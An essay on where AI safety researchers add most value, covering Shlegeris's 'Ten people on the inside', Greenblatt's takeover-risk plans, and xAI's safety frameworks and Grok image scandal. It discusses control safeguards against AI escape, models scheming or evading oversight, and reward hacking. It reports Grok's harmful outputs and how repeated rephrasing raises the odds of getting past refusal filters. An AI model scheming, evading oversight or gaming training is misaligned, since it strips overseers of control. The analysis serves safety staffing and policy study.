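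The next hire at a well-staffed company may be worth much more if they work on weaknesses that its existing safeguards share. Anthropic's plan, which it calls the Bumpers approach, shows what this work might involve. Its staff would check a model several times, in several ways, for signs of misalignment (aims that differ from what its developers intended). If they found any, they would return to an earlier step and try again until the signs stopped appearing. Anthropic hypothesizes that the resulting model would very probably be aligned, though it says it isn't certain. If all the checks have the same blind spot, a dangerous model could pass them all. A researcher who discovered the blind spot would be valuable however many people were already running the checks. Anthropic reported hiring for this plan across several teams, two of them new, which suggests that some of its recruits begin new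 lines of work instead of joining crowded ones.

### The O-ring model

Some work fails completely if one part fails. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in cold weather, although thousands of other components were sound. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) modeled a theory of how companies produce things on the accident.

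In Kremer's theory, production requires several tasks, and each worker has a quality q between 0 and 1. In *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development*, Collins interprets q as the probability that the worker performs the task properly. For a given number of tasks and amount of equipment, expected output is proportional to the product of the qualities, q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. Small differences in skill therefore have large effects. If ten workers each have a quality of 0.95, the product is about 0.60, but if each has a quality of 0.90, it is about 0.35. The encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* explains that the model also assumes a company can't substitute several less skilled workers for one highly skilled worker.

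The value of improving one task depends on how well colleagues do the others. With three tasks, raising the quality of one by 0.05 has these effects:

- If the other two are at 0.9, output rises by 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.04.
- If the other two are at 0.5, output rises by 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125.

The same improvement is worth more than three times as much alongside good colleagues. This complementarity favours the well-staffed company. If nobody does one of the other tasks, that task's quality is zero and the improvement is worth nothing.

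Kremer concluded that highly skilled workers will tend to work together. Suppose two firms each need two workers, a firm's output is the product of its workers' qualities, and the four available workers have qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If the two best workers join the same firm, total output is 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. If each firm gets one good worker and one weak one, total output is 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Someone replying to Xu observed that the right allocation of researchers depends on whether safety at an AI company works more like an O-ring, where one weak part can ruin the whole, or like Swiss cheese, where one layer can catch what another misses.

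Testing a model before release resembles an O-ring process. Somebody has to think of the danger, design a test that brings out the model's full abilities, run it on the version that customers will get, and persuade management to act on the result. Even a perfect test won't prevent any harm if management ignores it, so a lone researcher at xAI might be excellent at designing tests and still achieve little if the other steps go badly. Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it learned in training) is similar, because a thief needs only one way in.

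But candidates who use the O-ring model to choose between companies may draw the wrong conclusion. Kremer's firms sell separate products, so their total output is a sum. If one AI company's failure could cause a worldwide catastrophe, the world is safe only if every company succeeds, so workers' qualities should be multiplied across companies as well as within them.

Suppose a strong company has three tasks that each have a 0.9 chance of success, and a weak company has three that each have a 0.5 chance. The chance that both companies succeed at all their tasks is 0.9³ × 0.5³ ≈ 0.091. Increasing one task's chance by 0.05 raises this by about 0.005 at the strong company and about 0.009 at the weak one. The gain is now 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as large at the weak company. This assumes that the candidate can improve a task by the same amount at either company, and that each company's models are capable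 enough to cause the catastrophe. A candidate worried about harms that affect only one company's users should still add the companies' results together, as Kremer did.

### What studies of scientists have found

Economists have measured how much scientists depend on their colleagues by studying what happens when scientists suddenly lose them. Simpler comparisons are less reliable because good researchers tend to join good departments and would probably do well anywhere.

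Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly during their careers. Their co-authors' publication rates, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. The size of the loss depended more on how closely the co-author's research topics matched the star's than on whether the two had worked in the same place.

A loss of 5 to 8% after an outstanding collaborator dies is substantial, but far smaller than a factor of 29. Colleagues would have to matter much more at AI companies than they did in this study to cancel the advantage that logarithmic returns give a small team. However, the co-authors who lost a star usually still had other colleagues, students and equipment. Someone who joins a team of two might have almost none of these, which could have a much larger effect than losing one collaborator.

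The study also suggests why a very strong researcher might choose the large team. Making 40 colleagues 5% more productive would add the output of two people, while doing the same for three colleagues would add 15% of one person's output. Few new hires will be as influential as a scientific superstar, so this argument applies mainly to unusually senior candidates.

Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) studied a much larger disruption, the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, which began in 1933. Some departments lost many of their best people while others lost nobody. Using records from 1925 to 1938, Waldinger found no evidence that the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained became less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department. Even the loss of very distinguished scientists had no detectable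 effect on their department colleagues.

Direct collaborators did seem to matter. In a 2009 version of the same study, Waldinger estimated that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by about 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. This result and the one from Azoulay and colleagues suggest that scientists benefit mainly from people who work on the same problems, wherever they are. A researcher at a thinly staffed company could therefore keep some of the benefit by collaborating with outsiders, if the company allowed it. Unlike academics in the 1930s, who could write to friends at other universities about unpublished results, an employee at xAI may not be able to discuss an unreleased model with anyone at Anthropic.

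Less experienced people appear to need good colleagues more. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger studied doctoral students in mathematics whose departments had lost professors in the dismissals. A one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing their dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and of eventually becoming a full professor by 10. A recent graduate deciding between a large safety team and a tiny one is probably more like these students than the established scientists in Waldinger's other study.

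Established colleagues can also hold a field back. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After each death, the scientist's former collaborators tended to publish less in the field, but people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more on average, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. If the most respected safety researchers gather at one company and agree on what deserves attention, a newcomer elsewhere may be more likely to try something they have dismissed.

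In the best-known study of team size, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They scored a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the work it built on, a sign that it had replaced its predecessors. Small teams tended to produce disruptive work, while large ones tended to develop existing ideas. The difference remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it wasn't only because more original scientists prefer small teams.

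A "team" in this study is the group of people who wrote one paper or built one product. A company with 100 safety researchers can divide them into dozens of small groups, so the smaller size of xAI's safety staff is no reason to expect better ideas from them than from Anthropic's. A thinly staffed company also may not need disruptive ideas. Its most urgent work may be to install filters and tests that its competitors developed years ago, which is the kind of development that larger teams did more of.

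The studies suggest that colleagues raise a researcher's output by some percentage rather than several times over, at least for people who already know how to do research. Nobody has studied safety staff at AI companies in this way. Research on academic papers is also weak evidence about implementation work, where the people who train the model and run the product may matter more than fellow researchers.

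### Do AI research agents change the answer?

AI agents can now do some of the work that a new safety researcher would have done. Agents are probably best suited to tasks with a result that a test can measure, such as how often a model gives dangerous answers. An agent can then try many methods and keep whichever scores best.

AI agents are harder to rely on for deciding which safety research is worth doing, because a research proposal can't be scored until somebody has carried it out, and perhaps not even then. A contributor to a discussion on *rohinmshah's Shortform*, a page of notes by Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, compares AI systems to new employees at a growing non-profit, except that the organisation gets ten thousand copies of each, working 50 times faster than everyone else. If nobody can judge the new employees' work, they may take the organisation in a direction its founders never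 wanted.

How agents affect the value of a human hire depends on how a company distributes them. If each safety researcher directs ten agents, each of which does as much as one person, every team becomes eleven times as large. Under logarithmic returns, the 4th researcher still adds 29 times as much as the 101st, because the ratio between the team sizes hasn't changed. If every company instead has a shared pool of agents equivalent to 100 researchers, however many people it employs, the 4th human raises the total from 103 to 104, and the 101st raises it from 200 to 201. The 4th then adds only about twice as much as the 101st.

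That second calculation covers only work that agents can do. A team of three still has only three people to choose problems and judge results, so a fourth may be as valuable as before. Under the O-ring model, which multiplies the qualities of a project's tasks, a fourth could be even more valuable. Suppose a project consists of choosing a problem, running experiments and interpreting the results, each with a quality of 0.5. Improving the interpretation by 0.05 adds 0.0125 to the product. If agents raise the quality of the experiments to 0.95, the same improvement adds 0.024, almost twice as much.

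A lone researcher with good judgement could accomplish more at a thinly staffed company now than a few years ago, because AI agents can do some of the coding and experiments that would have required colleagues. But the researcher needs computing power to run the agents and permission to use them on the company's own models. If management provides neither, the researcher falls further behind better-supported teams at other companies that are using agents.

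## What could ten safety staff do in a company that gives safety little weight?

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of the safety research organisation Redwood Research considered how much a small team could achieve at a company whose management gives it little computing power or support. Ten is more safety staff than xAI or Meta's superintelligence group had at the last count, so someone joining either would probably start in a weaker position than the people in the essay.

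### The imagined company

Shlegeris distinguishes four kinds of AI developer by how carefully they would guard against misaligned AI. The most careful wants the chance that its AIs escape in their first year of use to be below 1%, or below 5% if the model is trying hard to defeat the safeguards. A reasonable developer in a great hurry takes more risk for lack of time. An unreasonable developer in a hurry is bad at installing safeguards and unwilling to put much effort into them. The fourth kind is fighting a war for survival and regards an AI takeover as no worse than defeat.

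The essay is about the unreasonable developer in a hurry. Ten of its employees are seriously worried about misalignment. The rest of the company talks about AI risk now and then, but doesn't take seriously the possibility that a model might scheme, or pretend to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Shlegeris thinks some leading companies will probably be like this if very powerful AI arrives soon, and that safety researchers spend too much time planning for responsible developers with a comfortable lead.

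The ten could attempt the same things as staff at a responsible company:

- gather concrete evidence of risk, so that more people want to reduce it
- add safeguards that make an AI less likely to escape or cause other serious harm
- do alignment research, with the aim of producing a model that people can be as comfortable as possible relying on

Shlegeris assumes that the company, like many start-ups, lets employees carry out their own ideas if they are willing to do the work. The ten keep this freedom only as long as tolerating them is less trouble than firing them, so their projects have to be cheap and can't make other people's jobs harder. The company would soon undo any safeguard that did. The team can build something complicated for its own use, but anything other teams have to deal with must be very simple.

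The best use of the team's time depends on whether competitors have equally powerful AI. If several companies do, Shlegeris would have the ten concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own company and leave research for public benefit to people elsewhere. If the careless company is well ahead, safety researchers at its competitors should perhaps prioritize research that the ten could use. So unless xAI takes a clear lead, someone who joins it mainly to publish research would neglect the work that only an insider can do.

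### Why ten might be much better than none

Shlegeris argues that ten people who thought hard about the problem could greatly reduce the danger from their company, and that ten is therefore "much better than zero". The essay gives no estimate of the reduction and no example of a real team that achieved it. The claim is plausible if a careless company has neglected easy, useful precautions, since a company's first basic filter can remove much more risk than its sixth layer of defence.

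To use a safety method that outsiders publish, a company needs someone to notice it, adapt it to the company's systems and argue for the time to install it. Ordinary engineers could do this, so having no safety staff may be less bad than it sounds. But at a company in a hurry, an engineer with a product deadline is unlikely to do all of it.

A candidate also can't infer the value of one more person from the comparison between ten people and none. Under the logarithmic model with V(n) = ln(n + 1), a team of ten is worth ln 11 ≈ 2.40. The fourth member adds ln(5/4) ≈ 0.22, or about 9% of that total, and the eleventh adds about 4%. If a team instead achieves almost nothing until it has all the necessary skills, the fourth member might add very little and the person who supplies the last missing skill might add a great deal. Someone thinking of joining two or three people at xAI should therefore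 find out whether the company intends to hire more.

A reader asked whether the essay implied that fewer safety staff should quit. Shlegeris replied that he usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic because it has many people who will try to install reasonable safeguards, so he thinks one more adds far less to implementation work there. He said a job at Anthropic might still make sense, especially for someone who would do exportable research.

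The argument for small teams leads to the same conclusion about implementation work. But Shlegeris was advising people who already had jobs at these companies. An existing employee knows the systems, may have earned colleagues' trust, and may hold a post that management wouldn't refill. A newcomer would need time to become as useful, and might find the company less tolerant than the one in the essay.

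### How much computing power would the team get?

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped develop many of the ideas in *Ten people on the inside*, explained this figure in the comments. If the company has about 1,000 researchers, ten people are 1% of them and might expect 1% of the computing power. Greenblatt had argued for more because managers could see several good reasons for some of the team's projects, such as checking how staff use AI within the company, training a model to give forecasts and advice, or using models to do safety research.

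Two people who work at large AI companies thought 3% was far too high. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff giving a personal view, suggested multiplying any estimate of a company's spending on computing by 3%, then asking whether a careless company in a hurry would give that much money to people working on a topic it didn't care about. Hatfield-Dodds thought the amount was probably larger than what OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team and then withheld.

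Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind also started from 1% but reduced it to about 0.3% for two reasons. A safety team needs less computing power than the teams that make models more capable. The company also presumably finds the safety team's projects less useful than its other research, or other researchers would already be doing them. Shah thought an unusually well-chosen team might get 1%.

At a company that spends $5 billion a year on computing, 3% is $150 million and 0.3% is $15 million. With 3%, each of the ten would have about three times as much computing power as the average researcher. That would be odd for people with so little influence, so Shah's lower estimate seems closer to what a careless company would allow. But Shah didn't consider the disagreement very important, because a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%.

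The commenters were writing in early 2025, when AI agents could do much less research than they can now. A team given a tenth of the computing power now loses labour as well as experiments, because it can run far fewer agents. This would probably hurt alignment research most. Basic safeguards that other companies have already worked out should need less labour and fewer experiments.

### Can safeguards avoid slowing anyone down?

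Shah's biggest objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's work harder. Shah thought Shlegeris was greatly underestimating how complicated companies' production systems are and how many constraints their builders must satisfy. Hatfield-Dodds agreed. Engineers tend to move on once a system barely works, so anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

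Small burdens also add up. If a new safeguard takes each of 1,000 colleagues five minutes a week, it uses about 83 hours a week in total, roughly what two full-time employees work. That is about a fifth of the ten safety staff's combined hours, and the colleagues who spend that time may see no need for the safeguard.

Shlegeris replied that Shah was relying too heavily on experience at Google, which has more complicated production systems than most companies, and that the ten staff would mostly work on AI systems the company uses internally. Shah allowed one exception to the objection. The team could review internal uses of AI after the fact, which would inconvenience some people but probably not many. It could make the reviews more welcome by adding analysis the company finds useful for other reasons.

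Both agree that a small team could do something useful without much resistance, but they disagree about how much more it could do. The answer probably varies between companies. xAI is young and may resemble the start-up that Shlegeris had in mind, while Meta's enormous consumer services make it more like Google. But the company in the essay is indifferent to safeguards rather than opposed to them. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, a former employee said that Elon Musk, xAI's founder, saw safety measures as censorship. A chief executive with that view might remove a safeguard even if it took up nobody's time.

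One reader of the essay suggested safeguards that improve the product, such as ones that catch jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Management would have a commercial reason to approve these, but for the same reason it might have built them without a safety team. Bronson Schoen later wrote that the ten people on the inside should prioritize work that the teams improving the models' abilities wouldn't do anyway. People considering such a job should ask themselves whether they are sure they will be able to do that.

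Schoen's main example is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task properly. Reward hacking increasingly makes models less capable as well as less safe, so companies have their own reasons to fix it. Schoen expects that, by default, they will keep adjusting the training tasks and the behaviour they can observe. Schoen contrasts this with research on inoculation prompting, which companies might not have pursued for commercial reasons alone. In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that the model is less likely to learn to cheat more generally.

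Even the only applicant for a safety job could therefore be replaceable, if engineers outside the safety team would have done the same work a few months later. The ten safety staff would contribute most by working on projects that management will tolerate but that have too little commercial value for any other team to take on.

### Does it matter which ten people?

Shah thought a very well-selected group might achieve something, but ten safety researchers chosen at random probably wouldn't accomplish much. Shlegeris agreed that at least some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which is unusual but not unknown among people who work on AI safety.

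Suppose one safety researcher in ten has these qualities. A random group of ten then has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one, but a group of three has only a 27% chance. A candidate who can win over sceptical managers is therefore especially valuable to a very small team, which probably has nobody else who can. An excellent researcher who dislikes office politics may be better off at Anthropic, where colleagues can do more of the persuading.

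Another commenter on *Ten people on the inside* described several ways the team could have great trouble carrying out even measures that need few resources. The company might restrict the flow of information between its teams, so the ten couldn't inspect risky projects themselves and would have to find somebody on each project to do it for them. Shah replied that this doesn't require deliberate restriction, because information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people unless the company works to improve it. Shah acknowledged that this view might reflect experience at Google, but was willing to bet that most Anthropic and OpenAI employees with an opinion on the matter would agree.

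The same commenter worried that management would see people concerned about misalignment as a constant source of trouble and stop hiring them. If a fifth of the team then left each year, ten people would become about five after three years. A tactless hire could be worse than an empty post, by convincing managers never to hire anyone similar. The commenter also imagined AI automating so much work that a few trusted people could run the company's most important project in secret, in which case the ten would still have jobs but might not know the project existed.

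One reader pointed out that a very irresponsible company might forbid the team to publish evidence of risk, or prevent the research from starting, because the results could damage the company. But the reader also thought managers might be sceptical of research done elsewhere. Evidence from the company's own models could then persuade them when a competitor's paper wouldn't, even if nobody outside the company saw it.

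### How Greenblatt ranks the situation

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, placed a small inside team fourth among five situations, ordered from the most political will to the least:

- **Plan A:** Strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly and under control.
- **Plan B:** The US government secures a lead of one to three years for concentrated safety work.
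- **Plan C:** The leading AI company has a lead of two to nine months and spends it on reducing misalignment risk. It then quickly hands work over to AIs, perhaps with makeshift safeguards.
- **Plan D:** The company shows very little interest, but a small team inside has some computing power. It tries to get useful research out of the AIs and to prepare for a handover that might be safe.
- **Plan E:** Almost nobody is working on the problem, so the priority is to create more political will.

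Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. After weighing how likely and how dangerous each situation is, Greenblatt recommended focusing on Plans C and D, and stressed how much depends on AI companies' staff and leaders.

The difference between Plans D and E is close to Shlegeris's difference between ten people and none. But even if the risk is much lower under Plan D, the team can't take credit for the whole reduction. A company that tolerates ten safety staff and gives them computing power probably has somewhat more responsible managers than one that has none, and those managers would make some better decisions even without the team. Someone who joined a careless company that already had nine safety staff wouldn't move it from Plan E to Plan D.

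Greenblatt's ranking also gives a reason to join a well-staffed company. Plan C needs a leading developer willing to use its lead for safety, and enough people to make good use of a few months. If Anthropic were that developer, its safety staff might suddenly have far more work than they could handle, and one more experienced researcher would be worth more than one would expect from the team's current size.

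### Have people taken or left jobs for these reasons?

No safety researcher appears to have said publicly that Shlegeris's argument led them to join or turn down a thinly staffed company. There is more evidence about people who left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of AGI (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), and that about 16 remained that August. He described the departures as people "individually giving up" as the company concentrated more on products, not as a coordinated protest. OpenAI had started with about three times as many safety staff as Shlegeris's imagined company, and lost almost half of them within a year.

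A reader of *Ten people on the inside* argued that such departures should make outsiders less optimistic. Insiders know better than anyone whether their work is making a company's models safer, so their leaving may suggest that it wasn't. Hatfield-Dodds thought that only one or two people had quit a leading company in protest at its safety policies, and that none of them had seen staying as a realistic option. Another commenter counted about six people who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left.

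Shlegeris, who had talked to many people who left AI companies they considered too incautious, said instead that most left because they found the company very unpleasant to work at and thought their research would go better elsewhere. Those are good reasons for a researcher to leave, but they are little evidence of what someone could have achieved by staying to install safeguards. One commenter thought staying would have been viable for someone willing to do that work and put up with the unpleasantness.

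A candidate for a job at xAI or Meta might learn more from people who left because of a company's leaders. One former OpenAI employee wrote in the same discussion that untrustworthy leadership was a significant factor in their decision to leave, but bad safety policies were not. They wanted OpenAI to improve its security, but thought it was very hard to know which safety policies a company should adopt.

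## What did xAI's safety team of two or three people achieve?

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, promising a safer alternative to OpenAI. For most of 2025, its safety team had two or three people, according to two sources cited in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post report by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok. Neither Musk nor xAI answered the reporters' detailed questions.

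In 2025 xAI published a framework for managing catastrophic risks and described filters it had built to block questions about biological weapons. At the end of the year, users of its image tool posted large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people on X, Musk's social network. The value of one more safety hire at such a company depends on how much the safety team affected each outcome.

### Grok 4 and the August framework

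xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, the document in which a developer sets out which dangers it tested for and what it found. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the team had skipped the tests, lacked the time to write them up, or failed to get permission to publish. Another employee can make up for a shortage of time but may do nothing to change a manager's mind.

Soon afterwards the company publicly asked people to join its safety team. The team had no more than three members for most of the year, so the request can't have produced many hires quickly. At least one safety post at xAI therefore probably stayed empty for months, consistent with the premise of the replaceability argument, though it isn't clear whether good applicants were scarce or managers were slow to hire them.

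In the same month, Grok caused a scandal by comparing itself to Hitler on X. According to Sizov's Ukrainian-language report on a later lawsuit (2026), an engineer named Devin Kim then worked on re-evaluating Grok's political bias and tendency to discriminate. Kim had joined xAI in 2024 and risen to a leadership position. If Kim wasn't one of the two or three people on the safety team, the headcount leaves out someone who did safety work.

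xAI's (2025) *Risk Management Framework*, dated 20 August, covers malicious use and loss of control. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI identified five steps at which Grok should not give substantial help: planning, getting around supply controls, obtaining materials, understanding what makes a pathogen dangerous, and carrying out the laboratory work. AI-powered filters scan users' conversations for these topics and return a brief refusal. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on training and instructing Grok to refuse, because outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional. xAI also published a model card for Grok 4 that month, with the results of some safety tests.

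xAI set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a biology and chemistry test that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether a model will lie under pressure. The honesty condition is very lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass.

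The 1-in-20 limit is stricter, but the protection it gives depends on how persistent a user is. Suppose a user needs help with all five steps, and Grok has an independent 5% chance of answering each request. If the user asks once about each step, the chance of getting all five answers is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. If the user tries 20 phrasings of each request, the chance of getting an answer for any one step is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%, and the chance of getting all five is about 11%.

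Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that blocks one version of a question tends to block others. Staff can also suspend the account long before the hundredth attempt, but only if someone notices the attempts, so a company with good filters still needs people to watch for abuse.

Much of the framework leaves decisions to management. If xAI learned of an imminent catastrophe, it "may" shut a system down, but it doesn't have to. It may also release a model despite a bad test result if it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. The framework doesn't give safety staff the power to stop a release.

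### The firing of Devin Kim

xAI fired Kim in September 2025. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, describes the lawsuit that Kim filed the following June. Kim alleges that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI and Kim's supervisor, rejected requests for safety mechanisms. Ba then allegedly fired Kim just before a presentation on AI safety to the company's leaders. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

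In October 2026 Kim repeated the accusations to the New York City Council. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports Kim's testimony that a boss had called safety work useless because AI "will kill us all anyway". Kim also described pressure to bypass safety features. A SpaceX representative at the hearing said she didn't know about the firing.

These are one side's allegations in a continuing dispute. If they are accurate, even an early employee in a senior post couldn't get basic safety measures approved, and a new recruit would have had less chance. Kim also says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored his instructions. If that is right, the obstacle was a manager between the safety advocates and the owner, and the presentation that Kim never gave might have made a difference.

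The August framework promised that employees could report breaches of it anonymously, with protection from retaliation. Kim's complaints may not have counted as such reports, but a firing the next month is unlikely to have encouraged colleagues to rely on the promise.

### What the law requires

The framework's successor, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (xAI, 2025), is dated 30 December. xAI says it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect two days later. The act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

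The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. xAI's August framework had focused on risks of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

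xAI kept both of its numerical conditions in the new framework. It added periodic audits, reviews of test results and safeguards before release, and annual comparisons with outside standards. Before using a model widely inside the company, it would also check for catastrophic risks, such as the model evading oversight.

These duties give a tiny safety team steady work and give managers a reason to cooperate with it. But they also reduce the credit the team can take, because once a law requires a framework, a company with no safety staff would still have to produce one. It would have to assign the job to an engineer or a lawyer, or pay a consultant, and the result might be worse. The law is a weaker explanation for xAI's August framework, which the company published before California's governor had signed the act.

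Neither framework mentions sexual images, which other laws already covered. In January 2026 California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop making and spreading such material. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* cites state laws on sexually explicit digital pictures of people who haven't consented, child sexual abuse material and unfair business practices. These laws forbid a result but don't require a company to test for it before a launch.

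### Three departures and 3 million images

Besides the safety team, a small group of senior employees oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour. Three of them announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. Siddiqui and colleagues don't say why the three left. The departures came before the worst of the image scandal, so it can't explain them, but they left xAI with fewer people who might have handled it.

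That month xAI built its image-editing tool into X, where anyone with an account could use it. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI had dated its new framework 30 December.

Many people had seen the problem months earlier. From spring 2025 onwards, one person who worked on the image generator often came across requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok fulfilled about 90% of them. A post on X in June that showed Grok responding to such requests got more than 27 million views. The Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) says that on 15 August, five days before the date of xAI's first framework, a coalition of 15 groups asked the authorities to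 investigate an earlier version of the image tool.

X's own safety teams repeatedly warned management that users could make sexual images of children or celebrities. The teams usually found child abuse material by comparing pictures with a database of known illegal images, which doesn't work on a picture that an AI has just made. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, they also struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI. With only two or three people on its safety team, xAI may have had nobody whose job was to answer them.

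Managers had reasons to leave the tool alone. Musk had been promoting "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to Grok. Average daily downloads of the Grok app rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same days in December.

xAI's response came in stages. It limited image generation to paying users, then announced that it would stop people making pictures of real people in revealing clothes wherever such pictures are illegal. The reporters found that users in the United States could still make them in the Grok app. Musk said he wasn't aware of any naked images of minors that Grok had made, and that the company immediately fixed any bug that let users get around its rules.

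xAI made a serious effort to recruit safety staff only after the scandal. It advertised several jobs, including one for an engineer to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to children, and another for a manager to deal with law enforcement. A candidate who applied in early 2026 would have found xAI more willing to hire than six months earlier, but would have arrived too late to prevent the scandal.

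### Was safety "a dead org"?

In February 2026 former employees told reporters that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Musk answered that safety is everyone's job.

Musk's view has some merit. An engineer who is building an image tool can add a filter more easily than a separate team that has to ask for one, and a company can set up a safety department to reassure outsiders and then ignore it. But even if everyone is responsible for safety, people who discover a danger need to know who will deal with it, and X's safety staff didn't. In both of its frameworks, xAI promises to designate "risk owners", particular people who must reduce particular risks. It also advertised for specialists after the scandal, which showed that it wasn't relying entirely on its other staff.

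The former employees' description goes too far if it means that xAI did no safety work, since the August framework describes working filters and tests. It is more believable as a description of how little influence the safety team had. People who leave a company unhappily may exaggerate its faults, and Musk had an obvious interest in defending xAI. The months of unheeded warnings about images are better evidence than either side's summary.

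### xAI after the merger with SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026. In October, Musk announced that the AI business would be called SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", a term President Trump had asked people to use.

The departures, the recruitment drive and the merger have made the 2025 headcount a poor guide to the team a recruit would join now. Candidates should find out who leads safety, how many people report to that person, and whether any of them can delay a release.

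Safety work on biology and cyberattacks has continued. According to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, SpaceX released Grok 4.7 in September 2026 with new safeguards and reported record scores on two tests of how well models block malicious requests, LatchBio for biology and HackerBench for cybersecurity. In 2025 xAI's only safeguard against cyberattacks was its general refusal policy, so this looks like a real advance. Neither test covers sexual images, though, and the 2025 team deserves little credit for what a reorganised company did a year later.

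Several states have sued over the images, including Virginia and Oregon, which sued on 23 November 2026. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports the Virginia attorney general's argument that most major developers had safeguards against such images and that Musk's companies chose not to install them. For these companies, the attorney general wrote, weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". SpaceXSI replied that it finds sexual content involving minors abhorrent and that it promptly tightened its protections when people misused the tool.

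New Mexico followed with an 83-page complaint on 1 December (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). The state says that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the defendants about Grok. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) points out that the state's announcement doesn't give the dates of these warnings. Only warnings from before December 2025 would show that management knew what the tool could do when it launched it on X.

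New Mexico is seeking $5,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, and Virginia is seeking $2,500. Both states also ask the court to make the companies give up profits, which could be far more expensive. If the states win, safety employees who later ask for a filter will have a financial argument for it as well as a moral one.

### What can the team take credit for?

xAI hasn't said who wrote its frameworks or built its filters, so any division of credit is partly guesswork. The safety team probably did much of the work on biological and chemical weapons, which was squarely within its job. It had a lot of help. SecureBio and three other organisations, including the research institute RAND, helped to identify the five steps at which Grok should refuse. Other researchers created the public tests that xAI used, and its method for measuring flattery came from Anthropic. Two or three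 people can cover a lot of ground by adapting what others have made.

The biology filters are probably the best evidence that the team changed something, because California's transparency act didn't require them and users had no reason to demand them. When a filter stops someone from learning how to grow a pathogen, newspapers don't report it, whereas 3 million sexualised images were highly visible. A record built from news reports will therefore make the team look less useful than it was.

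The team evidently couldn't ensure that Grok 4 was released with a safety report, and it didn't prevent the launch of the image tool on X. It isn't clear that anyone asked the team about the tool. Blaming the team for the images may be unfair, because its job was to prevent disasters such as cyberattacks, and others were responsible for the product's everyday safety.

### Would a fourth member have made a difference?

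A fourth member might well have sped up the work on frameworks and tests. If the Grok 4 report was late only because three people were too busy, a fourth could have finished it by July. A fourth member could also have taken calls from X's safety staff. That would have taken almost no effort, but X's management had already heard the warnings and launched the tool anyway.

The team could not have controlled the images by checking them by hand. At 273,000 sexualised images a day, three reviewers working eight hours would each have had to check about three a second. With a fourth reviewer, each would still have had to check more than two a second. Only an automatic filter, tighter rules for the tool, or a delayed launch could have controlled the images.

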